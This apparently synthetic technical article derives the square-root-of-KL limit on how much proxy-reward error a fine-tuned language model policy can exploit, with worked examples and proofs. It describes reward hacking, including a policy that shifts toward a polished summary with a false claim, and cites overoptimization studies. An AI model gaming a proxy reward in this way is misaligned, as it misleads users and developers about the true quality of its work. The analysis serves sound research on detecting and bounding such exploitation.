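# The square-root-of-KL limit on exploiting proxy error when the error is bounded or sub-Gaussian

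## Proxy error and how a fine-tuned policy exploits it

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and answers by sampling from that distribution, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. Once a model has learned to imitate written text, developers usually fine-tune it by scoring its responses to many prompts and adjusting it so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better, or from an automatic check such as a test suite.

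The score is a proxy for something harder to measure, and it is wrong about some responses. Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case. A reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT happened to favour metaphors about creatures, and the models took to writing about goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced 66.7 percent of them but only 2.5 percent of responses. This can happen without any part of the process detecting the flaw in the score. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that keeping the high-scoring responses is enough to concentrate probability on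 the score's mistakes.

### True gain, proxy gain and exploited error

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. The reference policy $\pi_0$ is the model before optimization, and the optimized policy $\pi$ is the model afterwards. The proxy reward $r(x,y)$ is the score that fine-tuning pushes up. The true reward $r^*(x,y)$ is the value that developers want the score to measure. Their difference is the proxy error,

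$$e(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y),$$

which is positive where the proxy overrates a response and negative where it underrates one.

The true reward is an idealization that developers approximate with expert review or with tests not used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so that they could measure both the gold and proxy scores for every policy.

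Let $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stand for the average over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ gives to them. Since $r = r^* + e$ for every single response, the averages add up in the same way under either policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} r^* + \mathbb{E}_{\pi} e, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r^* + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

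$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r^* - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r^*}_{\text{true gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} r}_{\text{proxy gain}} \;-\; \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e\right)}_{\text{exploited error}}.$$

The proxy gain equals the true gain plus the exploited error by definition, however the errors arose and whichever algorithm produced $\pi$, as long as the averages exist. Developers can observe the proxy gain, so any upper bound on the exploited error gives them a lower bound on the true gain.

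The identity contains only the change in the average error. If the proxy overrates every response by five points, the average error is five under both policies and the exploited error is zero. The offset doesn't affect the optimizer either. Best-of-$n$ sampling, for instance, draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the same response with or without the offset. An offset that varies from prompt to prompt is also harmless, because the prompts come from the same distribution before and after training. A reward model may overrate every poem and underrate every program without giving the policy anything to exploit. Gao and colleagues accordingly shift each of their reward models so that the initial policy scores zero on average. After that shift, the gap between proxy and gold score is the exploited error, and they interpret it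 as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy.

A proxy with the wrong scale shows exploited error even if it ranks responses perfectly. If $r = 2r^*$, for example, half of every proxy gain counts as exploited error. The two rewards therefore need common units before they are subtracted. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models for legal reasoning, handles this with the Regret Gap, a diagnostic equal to the proxy gain minus $\alpha$ times the true gain. The conversion factor $\alpha$ is fitted on the first tenth of the training run, and with $\alpha = 1$ the Regret Gap is the exploited error. The fit assumes that the two gains are proportional during that first tenth, so $\alpha$ can absorb exploitation that begins immediately.

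### One prompt, four responses

Take a single prompt, a request to summarize a letter, and suppose that the model can respond in only four ways.

| Response | $\pi_0$ | $r$ | $r^*$ | $e$ | $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Vague summary | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Accurate summary | 0.125 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Polished summary with a false claim | 0.125 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

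The proxy is right about three responses and overrates the fourth by two points. The average proxy reward rises from 0.875 under the reference policy to 1.8 under the optimized policy, a gain of 0.925. The average true reward rises from 0.625 to 1.0, a gain of 0.375. The average error was already 0.25 under the reference policy and rises to 0.80, so the exploited error is 0.55, and $0.925 - 0.55 = 0.375$, which matches the identity. The policy did improve, but about 60 percent of the proxy gain is exploited error.

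### KL divergence, and why fine-tuning restrains it

How much error a policy can exploit depends on how far it has moved from the reference. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, the four ratios are 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, and weighting their logarithms by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 gives 0.33 nats. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the optimized policy gives a response that the reference policy never gives.

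Developers limit the KL divergence from the reference policy either by capping it or by subtracting a penalty and maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{\pi} r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. The main reason, given in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), is that the penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors are hopefully small. The paper adds that training code often adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty behave much like a cap. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) lists two further reasons, which are to keep the policy from drifting away from natural language and from forgetting earlier skills.

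KL is also easy to estimate from sampled responses, without summing over all possible ones. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), which training code already has for every response it samples. The limit applies to the whole response, so a reported figure of 0.02 nats per token counts as 10 nats for a response of 500 tokens. Other measures of distance would also work in the theory. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average error with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. It therefore grows much faster when a policy comes to favour responses that were once very rare.

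The exact solution to the penalized objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). The optimized policy in the table is the solution for $\beta = 1.44$. At that value the factor doubles with each point of reward, so the four reference probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and then divided by 2.5. Because the formula uses $r$ and not $r^*$, a point of error raises a response's probability exactly as much as a point of true reward does.

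*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that got better performance without the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The limit on exploited error holds with or without the penalty, because it depends on the divergence a policy has reached, regardless of what limited that divergence.

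### Total variation and sub-Gaussian tails

The simplest way to relate the distance between two policies to the change in average error is through the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the policies give to any one event. It lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the event "an accurate or a polished summary" has probability 0.25 under the reference policy and 0.6 under the optimized one. No other event shows a larger difference, so the distance is 0.35. If the errors span a range of width $M$, moving from one policy to the other can change the average error by at most $M$ times the total variation distance. Here $M = 2$, so the bound is 0.70, while the actual change is 0.55. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

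Many reward models have no built-in range, since, as Mroueh notes, their last layer is linear and can output any number. For such scores a condition on the tails has to replace the width $M$, and the tool for stating it is the moment-generating function of the centred error,

$$m(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} \exp\!\big(\lambda\,(e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e)\big).$$

The exponential magnifies large errors, so $m$ stays moderate only if large errors are rare enough. In the example, the centred error is $-0.25$ with probability 0.875 and $1.75$ with probability 0.125, so $m(1) = 1.40$ and $\log m(1) = 0.34$.

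The error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $\log m(\lambda) \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for every real $\lambda$. The name comes from the normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, which meets the condition with equality. For the four responses, $\sigma = 1$ works. At $\lambda = 1$ the bound is 0.5 and $\log m(\lambda)$ is 0.34, and at $\lambda = 2$ they are 2 and 1.54. By Hoeffding's lemma, half the width of the error's range is always a valid $\sigma$, but the standard deviation can be too small. Here it is 0.66, which would give a bound of only 0.22 at $\lambda = 1$, below the actual 0.34.

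Some distributions don't satisfy the condition for any $\sigma$. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail decays more slowly than any exponential, $m(\lambda)$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't bound the average error without an assumption about the tails.

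### The limit

If the proxy error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ under the reference policy, no policy can raise the average error by more than $\sigma$ times the square root of twice its KL divergence from the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Mroueh states the inequality for the reward, as a limit on how much any alignment method can increase it, but it holds for any function with sub-Gaussian tails, so it also applies to $e$. Wahi states the bounded case directly for the error, as $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is the same expression with $\sigma = M/2$.

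The right-hand side is the margin. Subtracting it from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on the policy's true gain. The next table shows this calculation for the four responses with $\sigma = 1$, first for the policy above and then for policies with weaker penalties. As $\beta$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the polished summary with the false claim.

| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Exploited error | True gain | Margin | Guaranteed true gain |
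|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0.33 | 0.925 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.647 | 1.141 | 0.505 | 1.452 | 0.195 |
| towards 0 | 2.08 | 2.125 | 1.750 | 0.375 | 2.039 | 0.086 |

The proxy gain more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the true gain rises and then returns to its initial value. Gao and colleagues measured a similar pattern in language models, where the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The exploited error must stay below the margin, and it does in all three rows.

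The limit caps the added error but does not guarantee that the true reward improves. Suppose the false claim does harm, so that the polished summary has a true reward of $-1$ instead of $1$. The proxy scores don't change, so training with $\beta = 1.44$ yields the same policy, with the same KL divergence of 0.33 nats and the same proxy gain of 0.925. But the largest error is now 4, the exploited error is 1.1, and the true reward falls by 0.175. The limit still holds, but with $\sigma = 2$ the margin is 1.63, which is larger than the proxy gain, so it guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 0.70.

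The margin is also not an estimate of how much error a policy has exploited. Wahi constructs a case with three equally probable outputs, all worthless, where the proxy gives one point to the second. A policy that moves 0.28 nats towards the first output lowers the average error by 0.18, while one that moves 0.013 nats towards the second output raises it by 0.07. The margin for the policy that raises the error is 0.08, only slightly above the actual increase, but the margin for the policy that lowers it is still positive, at 0.37.

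The proxy gain has an upper bound of the same form, with the proxy reward's sub-Gaussian parameter in place of the error's. The guaranteed true gain can therefore be positive only if the error's parameter is smaller than the proxy reward's, whatever the KL divergence.

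## Proof for bounded error: Hoeffding's lemma and Pinsker's inequality

Suppose that the proxy error lies in an interval of width $M$ for every prompt and response. Then every policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e\right| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

One proof uses total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality, and another uses the moment-generating function and Hoeffding's lemma. Both give the same constant, $\sigma = M/2$ in the sub-Gaussian form of the limit.

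### One distribution over prompts and responses

A policy is a separate distribution for each prompt, but the inequalities in both proofs compare two single distributions. Wahi and Mroueh bridge this gap by treating the prompt and the response as one outcome $z = (x,y)$. If $D(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, the outcome has probability $Q(z) = D(x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$ before training and $P(z) = D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$ afterwards. The factor $D(x)$ cancels in the ratio, so

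$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x,y} D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

which is the KL divergence for each prompt, averaged over prompts. A developer therefore needs only this average, and not the divergence on every prompt. The cancellation depends on using the same mix of prompts before and after. If the mix changed, the joint divergence would include a further term for the difference between the two prompt distributions.

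Bounding the error prompt by prompt and then averaging gives a bound at least as tight as the joint one, because the square root is concave. For example, if two prompts are equally common, $M = 2$, and training moves the policy by 0.66 nats on one prompt and not at all on the other, the separate bounds are 1.15 and 0, which average 0.58. The joint bound, computed from the average divergence of 0.33 nats, is 0.81.

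The width $M$ only has to cover the errors on each prompt separately. Suppose a reward model overrates responses by 4 to 5 points when the prompt asks for a poem and underrates them by 4 to 5 points when it asks for a program. The errors span 10 points in total, but subtracting a constant from all the errors on a prompt doesn't change the exploited error. We can therefore subtract each prompt's midpoint and use $M = 1$.

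Within a prompt, however, $M$ has to cover every response that the reference policy could give. Wahi notes that a language model with ordinary sampling gives positive probability to every allowed finite sequence of tokens. A sample of responses therefore cannot establish $M$, which has to come from known limits on the two rewards.

### Total variation and Pinsker's inequality

Let $c$ be the midpoint of the error's interval, so that $|e - c| \le M/2$. Both distributions sum to one, so subtracting $c$ from the error leaves the change in its average as it was:

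$$\mathbb{E}_P e - \mathbb{E}_Q e = \sum_z \big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)\big(e(z)-c\big) \le \frac{M}{2}\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)| = M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The last equality holds because the total probability gained by some outcomes equals the total lost by the others. This total is the total variation distance, because the event containing all the outcomes that gain has the largest difference in probability between the two distributions. Adding the gains and the losses therefore gives twice the total variation distance. In the letter example, the gains and the losses each total 0.35.

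Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, completes the proof. Gozlan and Léonard call it the Csiszár–Kullback–Pinsker inequality in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010). Austin notes in *Measure Concentration and the Weak Pinsker Property* (2017) that later work established the optimal constant. One way to prove the inequality is to reduce the problem to two outcomes.

Let $A$ be the event that collects the outcomes whose probability rises, with $p = P(A)$ and $q = Q(A)$, so that $\mathrm{TV} = p - q$. The contribution of $A$ to the divergence splits into two parts:

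$$\sum_{z\in A} P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + p\sum_{z\in A}\frac{P(z)}{p}\log\frac{P(z)/p}{Q(z)/q}.$$

The sum on the right is itself a KL divergence, between the two distributions restricted to $A$ and rescaled. A KL divergence is never negative: since $\log t \le t - 1$, its negative $\sum P\log(Q/P)$ is at most $\sum (Q - P)$ over the outcomes that $P$ can produce, and this sum is at most zero. Dropping the last part can therefore only lower the total. The same step for the outcomes outside $A$ gives

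$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathrm{kl}(p,q) := p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It remains to show that $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. Fix $q$ and let $h(p) = \mathrm{kl}(p,q) - 2(p-q)^2$. Both $h$ and its first derivative are zero at $p = q$, and the second derivative is

$$h''(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 4.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, the second derivative is never negative. So $h$ is convex, with its minimum of zero at $p = q$. This proves Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}^2$. Gozlan and Léonard's survey contains a shorter argument, attributed to Talagrand, that expands the logarithm and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to all outcomes at once.

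For the letter summary, with $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.25$, the three quantities are $\mathrm{KL} = 0.331$, $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) = 0.274$ and $2(p-q)^2 = 0.245$. Replacing total variation with KL raises the bound on the exploited error from 0.70 to 0.81, while the actual exploited error is 0.55. About half of the slack therefore comes from the total variation bound, which assumes that all the probability moves from the least overrated responses to the most overrated ones. Here, some of the probability lost by the refusal and the vague summary goes to the accurate summary, whose error is also zero.

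*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) similarly uses Pinsker's inequality for a softened version of best-of-$n$, together with a bound on the KL divergence between the policies selected by the true reward and by the proxy. For ordinary best-of-$n$, Mroueh bounds the total variation distance directly, by $n^{-1/(n-1)}(1 - 1/n)$. With $n = 4$ this gives a margin of $0.47M$, whereas applying Pinsker's inequality to his bound on the KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives $0.56M$. With $n = 16$ the margins are $0.78M$ and $0.96M$. A developer who knows how the optimizer works can thus get a somewhat tighter bound than the general limit.

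Grouping outcomes by whether their probability rises ignores the size of their errors. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a version of the two-outcome reduction that applies to the error itself. Rescale the error to $X = (e - e_{\min})/M$, which lies between 0 and 1, and attach to every outcome an independent random number $u$, uniform between 0 and 1. Attaching $u$ doesn't change the KL divergence, since $u$ has the same distribution in both cases. The event $u \le X$ has probability $\mathbb{E}_P X$ under the optimized policy and $\mathbb{E}_Q X$ under the reference policy, so grouping outcomes by this event gives

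$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_P X,\ \mathbb{E}_Q X\big) \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

Applying $\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$ and multiplying by $M$ gives the theorem again, without using total variation. If the average error under the reference policy is known, solving for the largest possible $\mathbb{E}_P X$ without this relaxation gives a tighter bound. In the example, that average is 0.25, so $\mathbb{E}_Q X = 0.125$. At 0.331 nats, $\mathbb{E}_P X$ can be at most 0.456, which limits the exploited error to 0.66 instead of 0.81. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, lists Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of the kl inequality, a similar bound for averages of random samples.

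### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

The other proof begins with an inequality that holds for any function $g$ of the outcome, bounded or not, as long as the averages in it are finite:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\, g \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q \exp(g).$$

To prove it, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_Q\exp(g)$ and define a third distribution $R(z) = Q(z)\exp(g(z))/Z$, which shifts probability towards outcomes where $g$ is large. Since $\log(P/R) = \log(P/Q) - g + \log Z$, averaging under $P$ gives

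$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \mathbb{E}_P\, g + \log Z.$$

The left-hand side is nonnegative, so rearranging gives the inequality. Equality holds exactly when $P = R$. *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives a different proof for distributions on a finite set. That proof draws exponentially many long sequences from $Q$ and bounds the largest total of $g$ among them.

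Now take $g$ to be $\lambda$ times the centred error, for some $\lambda > 0$. With $m(\lambda)$ as the moment-generating function of the centred error,

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log m(\lambda).$$

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) derives the inequality in this form and then chooses the best $\lambda$. For the letter summary at $\lambda = 1$, the left-hand side is 0.55 and the right-hand side is $0.331 + 0.337 = 0.67$. The best choice, $\lambda = 0.88$, lowers the bound on the exploited error to 0.66, which matches the two-outcome bound because the error in the example takes only two values.

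The case of equality also shows which policies exploit the most error. These policies multiply each reference probability by $\exp(\lambda e)$ and rescale. They are the exact solutions to the penalized objective when the reward is the error alone and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A policy trained on the proxy reward differs from them unless the true reward is the same for all responses to a prompt or varies in proportion to the error.

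### Hoeffding's lemma

To make the bound usable without knowing the whole distribution of errors, one needs an upper limit on $\log m(\lambda)$. Hoeffding's lemma provides it for any error with range width $M$:

$$\log m(\lambda) \le \frac{\lambda^2M^2}{8}\qquad\text{for every real }\lambda.$$

Here the lemma bounds a change in an average. Statisticians mostly use it to bound the probability of large deviations, and *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) introduces it for that purpose.

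Write $\psi(\lambda) = \log m(\lambda)$, and let $Q_\lambda$ be the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(\lambda e)$ and rescaled to sum to one. Differentiating the logarithm once gives

$$\psi'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda} e - \mathbb{E}_{Q} e,$$

the change in average error caused by the reweighting. Differentiating again gives

$$\psi''(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda} e^2 - \big(\mathbb{E}_{Q_\lambda} e\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{Q_\lambda}(e),$$

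the variance of the error under the reweighted distribution.

Reweighting changes the probability of each error but keeps all errors in the original interval, so none lies more than $M/2$ from the midpoint. The average squared distance from the midpoint is therefore at most $M^2/4$. The variance is no larger, because the mean is the point that minimizes average squared distance. So $\psi''(\lambda) \le M^2/4$ for every $\lambda$. Since $\psi(0) = 0$ and $\psi'(0) = 0$, integrating twice gives $\psi(\lambda) \le \lambda^2M^2/8$.

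This gives the sub-Gaussian condition with $\sigma = M/2$. The standard deviation under the reference policy can be too small to serve as $\sigma$, because the proof needs a bound on the variance under every reweighted distribution. In the letter example, the variance is 0.44 under the reference policy but reaches 1 when reweighting makes the polished summary as probable as the other three responses together.

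*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) and *Improved Hoeffding's Lemma and Hoeffding's Tail Bounds* (2020) prove the lemma by a different argument. An exponential curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points, so replacing the error with one that has the same average but takes only the two extreme values never lowers the moment-generating function. For this two-valued error, the second derivative of the logarithm of the moment-generating function is $M^2\tau(1-\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the reweighted probability of the larger value, and again $\tau(1-\tau) \le 1/4$. Pinsker's inequality also relies on the bound $p(1-p) \le 1/4$, and Austin notes that the two results are equivalent when Pinsker's inequality has its optimal constant.

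The two-value argument also gives a smaller constant when the reference policy's average error is in the upper half of its range. At $\lambda = 0$, $\tau$ equals the position of the average error within the range, and it increases with $\lambda$. If the average is nine tenths of the way up the range, $\tau(1-\tau)$ never exceeds 0.09 for positive $\lambda$, and $0.3M$ can replace $0.5M$ as $\sigma$ when bounding an increase in error. But an average that high requires a proxy that overrates most ordinary responses. If the average is in the lower half of the range, $\tau$ passes through $1/2$ as $\lambda$ grows, and the argument gives $M/2$ again.

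### Choosing lambda

Putting Hoeffding's lemma into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2}{8}.$$

A small $\lambda$ makes the first term large, and a large $\lambda$ makes the second term large. Their product is $\mathrm{KL}\,M^2/8$ whatever $\lambda$ is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at $\lambda = \sqrt{8\,\mathrm{KL}}/M$, and the sum is then

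$$2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}\,M^2}{8}} = M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}} = \frac{M}{2}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.81$ makes each term equal to 0.41. Negative values of $\lambda$ give the same limit on how far the average error can fall, so the bound holds in both directions. If the divergence is zero, the policies are identical and have the same average error, so the bound holds trivially.

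No smaller constant works for all bounded errors. For example, if the error is either 0 or $M$ and a policy raises the probability of $M$ from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is 0.0201 nats, the exploited error is $0.1M$ and the bound is $0.1003M$. The gap shrinks further as the raised probability gets closer to 0.5.

### Range width and maximum absolute value

Mroueh writes the bounded case for a reward as $\|r\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that the reward can take. Written for the error, with $B$ as its largest absolute value, this is $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Wahi's version has the range width $M$ and a 2 in the denominator. The two formulas agree if the error runs from $-B$ to $B$, because then $M = 2B$ and

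$$M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} = 2B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2} = B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

For any other range, the width $M$ gives a smaller margin than the largest absolute error $B$. The errors in the letter example run from 0 to 2, so $M$ and $B$ are both 2, and the margins are 0.81 and 1.63 respectively. Adding 5 to every proxy score would raise $B$ to 7 without changing $M$ or the policy. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every error makes the two margins equal, because the largest absolute value is then $M/2$.

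Using the maximum absolute error $B$ in place of the range width $M$ is a more serious mistake, because the resulting bound can be too small. Suppose the error is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, so $B = 1$ and $M = 2$, and training raises the probability of $1$ to 0.6. The average error rises by 0.2. The correct bound on this rise is 0.2007, but using $B$ gives 0.1003, about half the actual rise.

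Papers also differ in how they scale total variation. Mroueh defines it as half of a supremum over functions with absolute value at most 1, so it lies between 0 and 1. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) omits the half, so its distance runs from 0 to 2. Austin also uses the doubled distance, and so writes Pinsker's inequality with $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the right. Both conventions give the same limit on the exploited error, provided that the definition and the inequality use the same convention.

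The appendix of *Beyond Imitation* (2025) mixes two conventions for total variation distance. It proves that in a task of $H$ steps, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus $2H$ times the largest absolute error per step. The derivation multiplies the distance by 2, which is correct if its maximum is 1, but then says the distance is at most 2. The final $2H$ is correct, but taking the stated maximum literally would give $4H$. The bound contains no KL divergence, so it subtracts the same amount however little the policy has moved. For a single step with errors from $-B$ to $B$, that amount is $M = 2B$. The square-root margin is smaller than this until the divergence reaches 2 nats.

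### When both rewards lie between 0 and 1

If the proxy and true rewards both lie in $[0,1]$, their difference lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the range width is at most 2 and the margin at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. As Wahi also points out, the average error always lies between $-1$ and $1$, since it is the difference of two averages in $[0,1]$. The limit applies to the change in this average, which could be as large as 2 if the proxy at first underrated every response by a full point and training then found responses that it overrates by a full point. If the average error under the reference policy is known, the exploited error also can't exceed 1 minus that average.

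The width $M$ can be smaller if the proxy errs in only one direction. Suppose a test suite gives a program 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A suite that passes some incorrect programs and fails some correct ones has errors of 1, 0 and $-1$, so $M = 2$. If the suite never fails a correct program, the error is 0 or 1, so $M = 1$. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, the margin is 0.45 for the first suite and 0.22 for the second.

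Wahi's numerical example shows the effect of the width and of where the errors lie. It compares two proxies, both on a scale from 0 to 1, over five possible outputs with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. Proxy A makes its large errors on the two rarest outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one by 0.9. Reweighting the reference probabilities by $\exp(5r)$, which is the exact solution for $\beta = 0.2$, gives the following values.

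| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual range width $M$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| KL (nats) | 0.954 | 0.224 |
| Proxy gain | 0.449 | 0.114 |
| Exploited error | 0.098 | 0.222 |
| True gain | 0.351 | −0.109 |
| Margin with the actual width | 0.691 | 0.318 |
| Margin with $M = 2$ | 1.381 | 0.669 |

Using the actual widths instead of 2 roughly halves both margins, but neither proxy gain exceeds its margin, so the limit doesn't guarantee that either policy improved. That is correct for proxy B, where the true reward fell. For proxy A the true reward rose by 0.351, but the limit can't establish this because it allows for the worst arrangement of errors within the range. The policy trained on proxy A exploits only 14 percent of its margin, while the policy trained on proxy B exploits 70 percent after moving less than a quarter as far.

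## Sub-Gaussian error and the Bobkov–Götze equivalence

Hoeffding's lemma is the only step in the moment-generating-function proof that requires a finite range, and any other upper bound on $\log m(\lambda)$ can replace it. For errors without a finite range, the sub-Gaussian condition $\log m(\lambda) \le \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ provides such a bound. Conversely, if the resulting limit holds for every policy, the error must be sub-Gaussian.

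### From the tail condition to the limit

Putting the condition into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and dividing by $\lambda$ gives, for every positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

As in the bounded case, the sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$. The sum is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For example, with $\sigma = 1$ and a divergence of 2 nats, $\lambda$ is 2, both terms are 1, and the exploited error is at most 2.

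This argument uses only positive $\lambda$, because negative values limit how far the average error can fall. Underrated responses therefore matter less than overrated ones. Suppose a faulty format check deducts 10 points from 1 in 100 good responses, so the error is $-10$ with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The condition holds for positive $\lambda$ with $\sigma = 0.995$, the standard deviation of the error, but would need $\sigma = 3.27$ to hold for negative $\lambda$ as well. The lower tail still has some influence through the standard deviation. $\sigma$ can never be smaller than the standard deviation, because $\log m(\lambda)$ is close to $\lambda^2$ times half the variance when $\lambda$ is small.

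The bound at a given KL divergence also uses the sub-Gaussian condition at only one value of $\lambda$. A developer who keeps the divergence below $K$ nats therefore needs the condition only for $\lambda$ up to $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which is about 4.5 for $K = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$.

If $m(\lambda)$ is finite for at least one positive $\lambda$, even an unbounded error cannot have an infinite average under any policy with finite KL divergence. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the positive part of the centred error has an average of at most $(\mathrm{KL} + \log(1 + m(\lambda)))/\lambda$ under such a policy.

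### The converse

A simple policy shows why the limit restricts the tail. Let the policy draw responses from the reference policy until it finds one whose error is at least $t$ above the average, and return that one. If such responses have probability $q$ under the reference policy, the new policy multiplies the probability of each by $1/q$, so its KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$. Its exploited error is at least $t$. If the limit holds for this policy, then $t \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/q)}$, which rearranges to

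$$q \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

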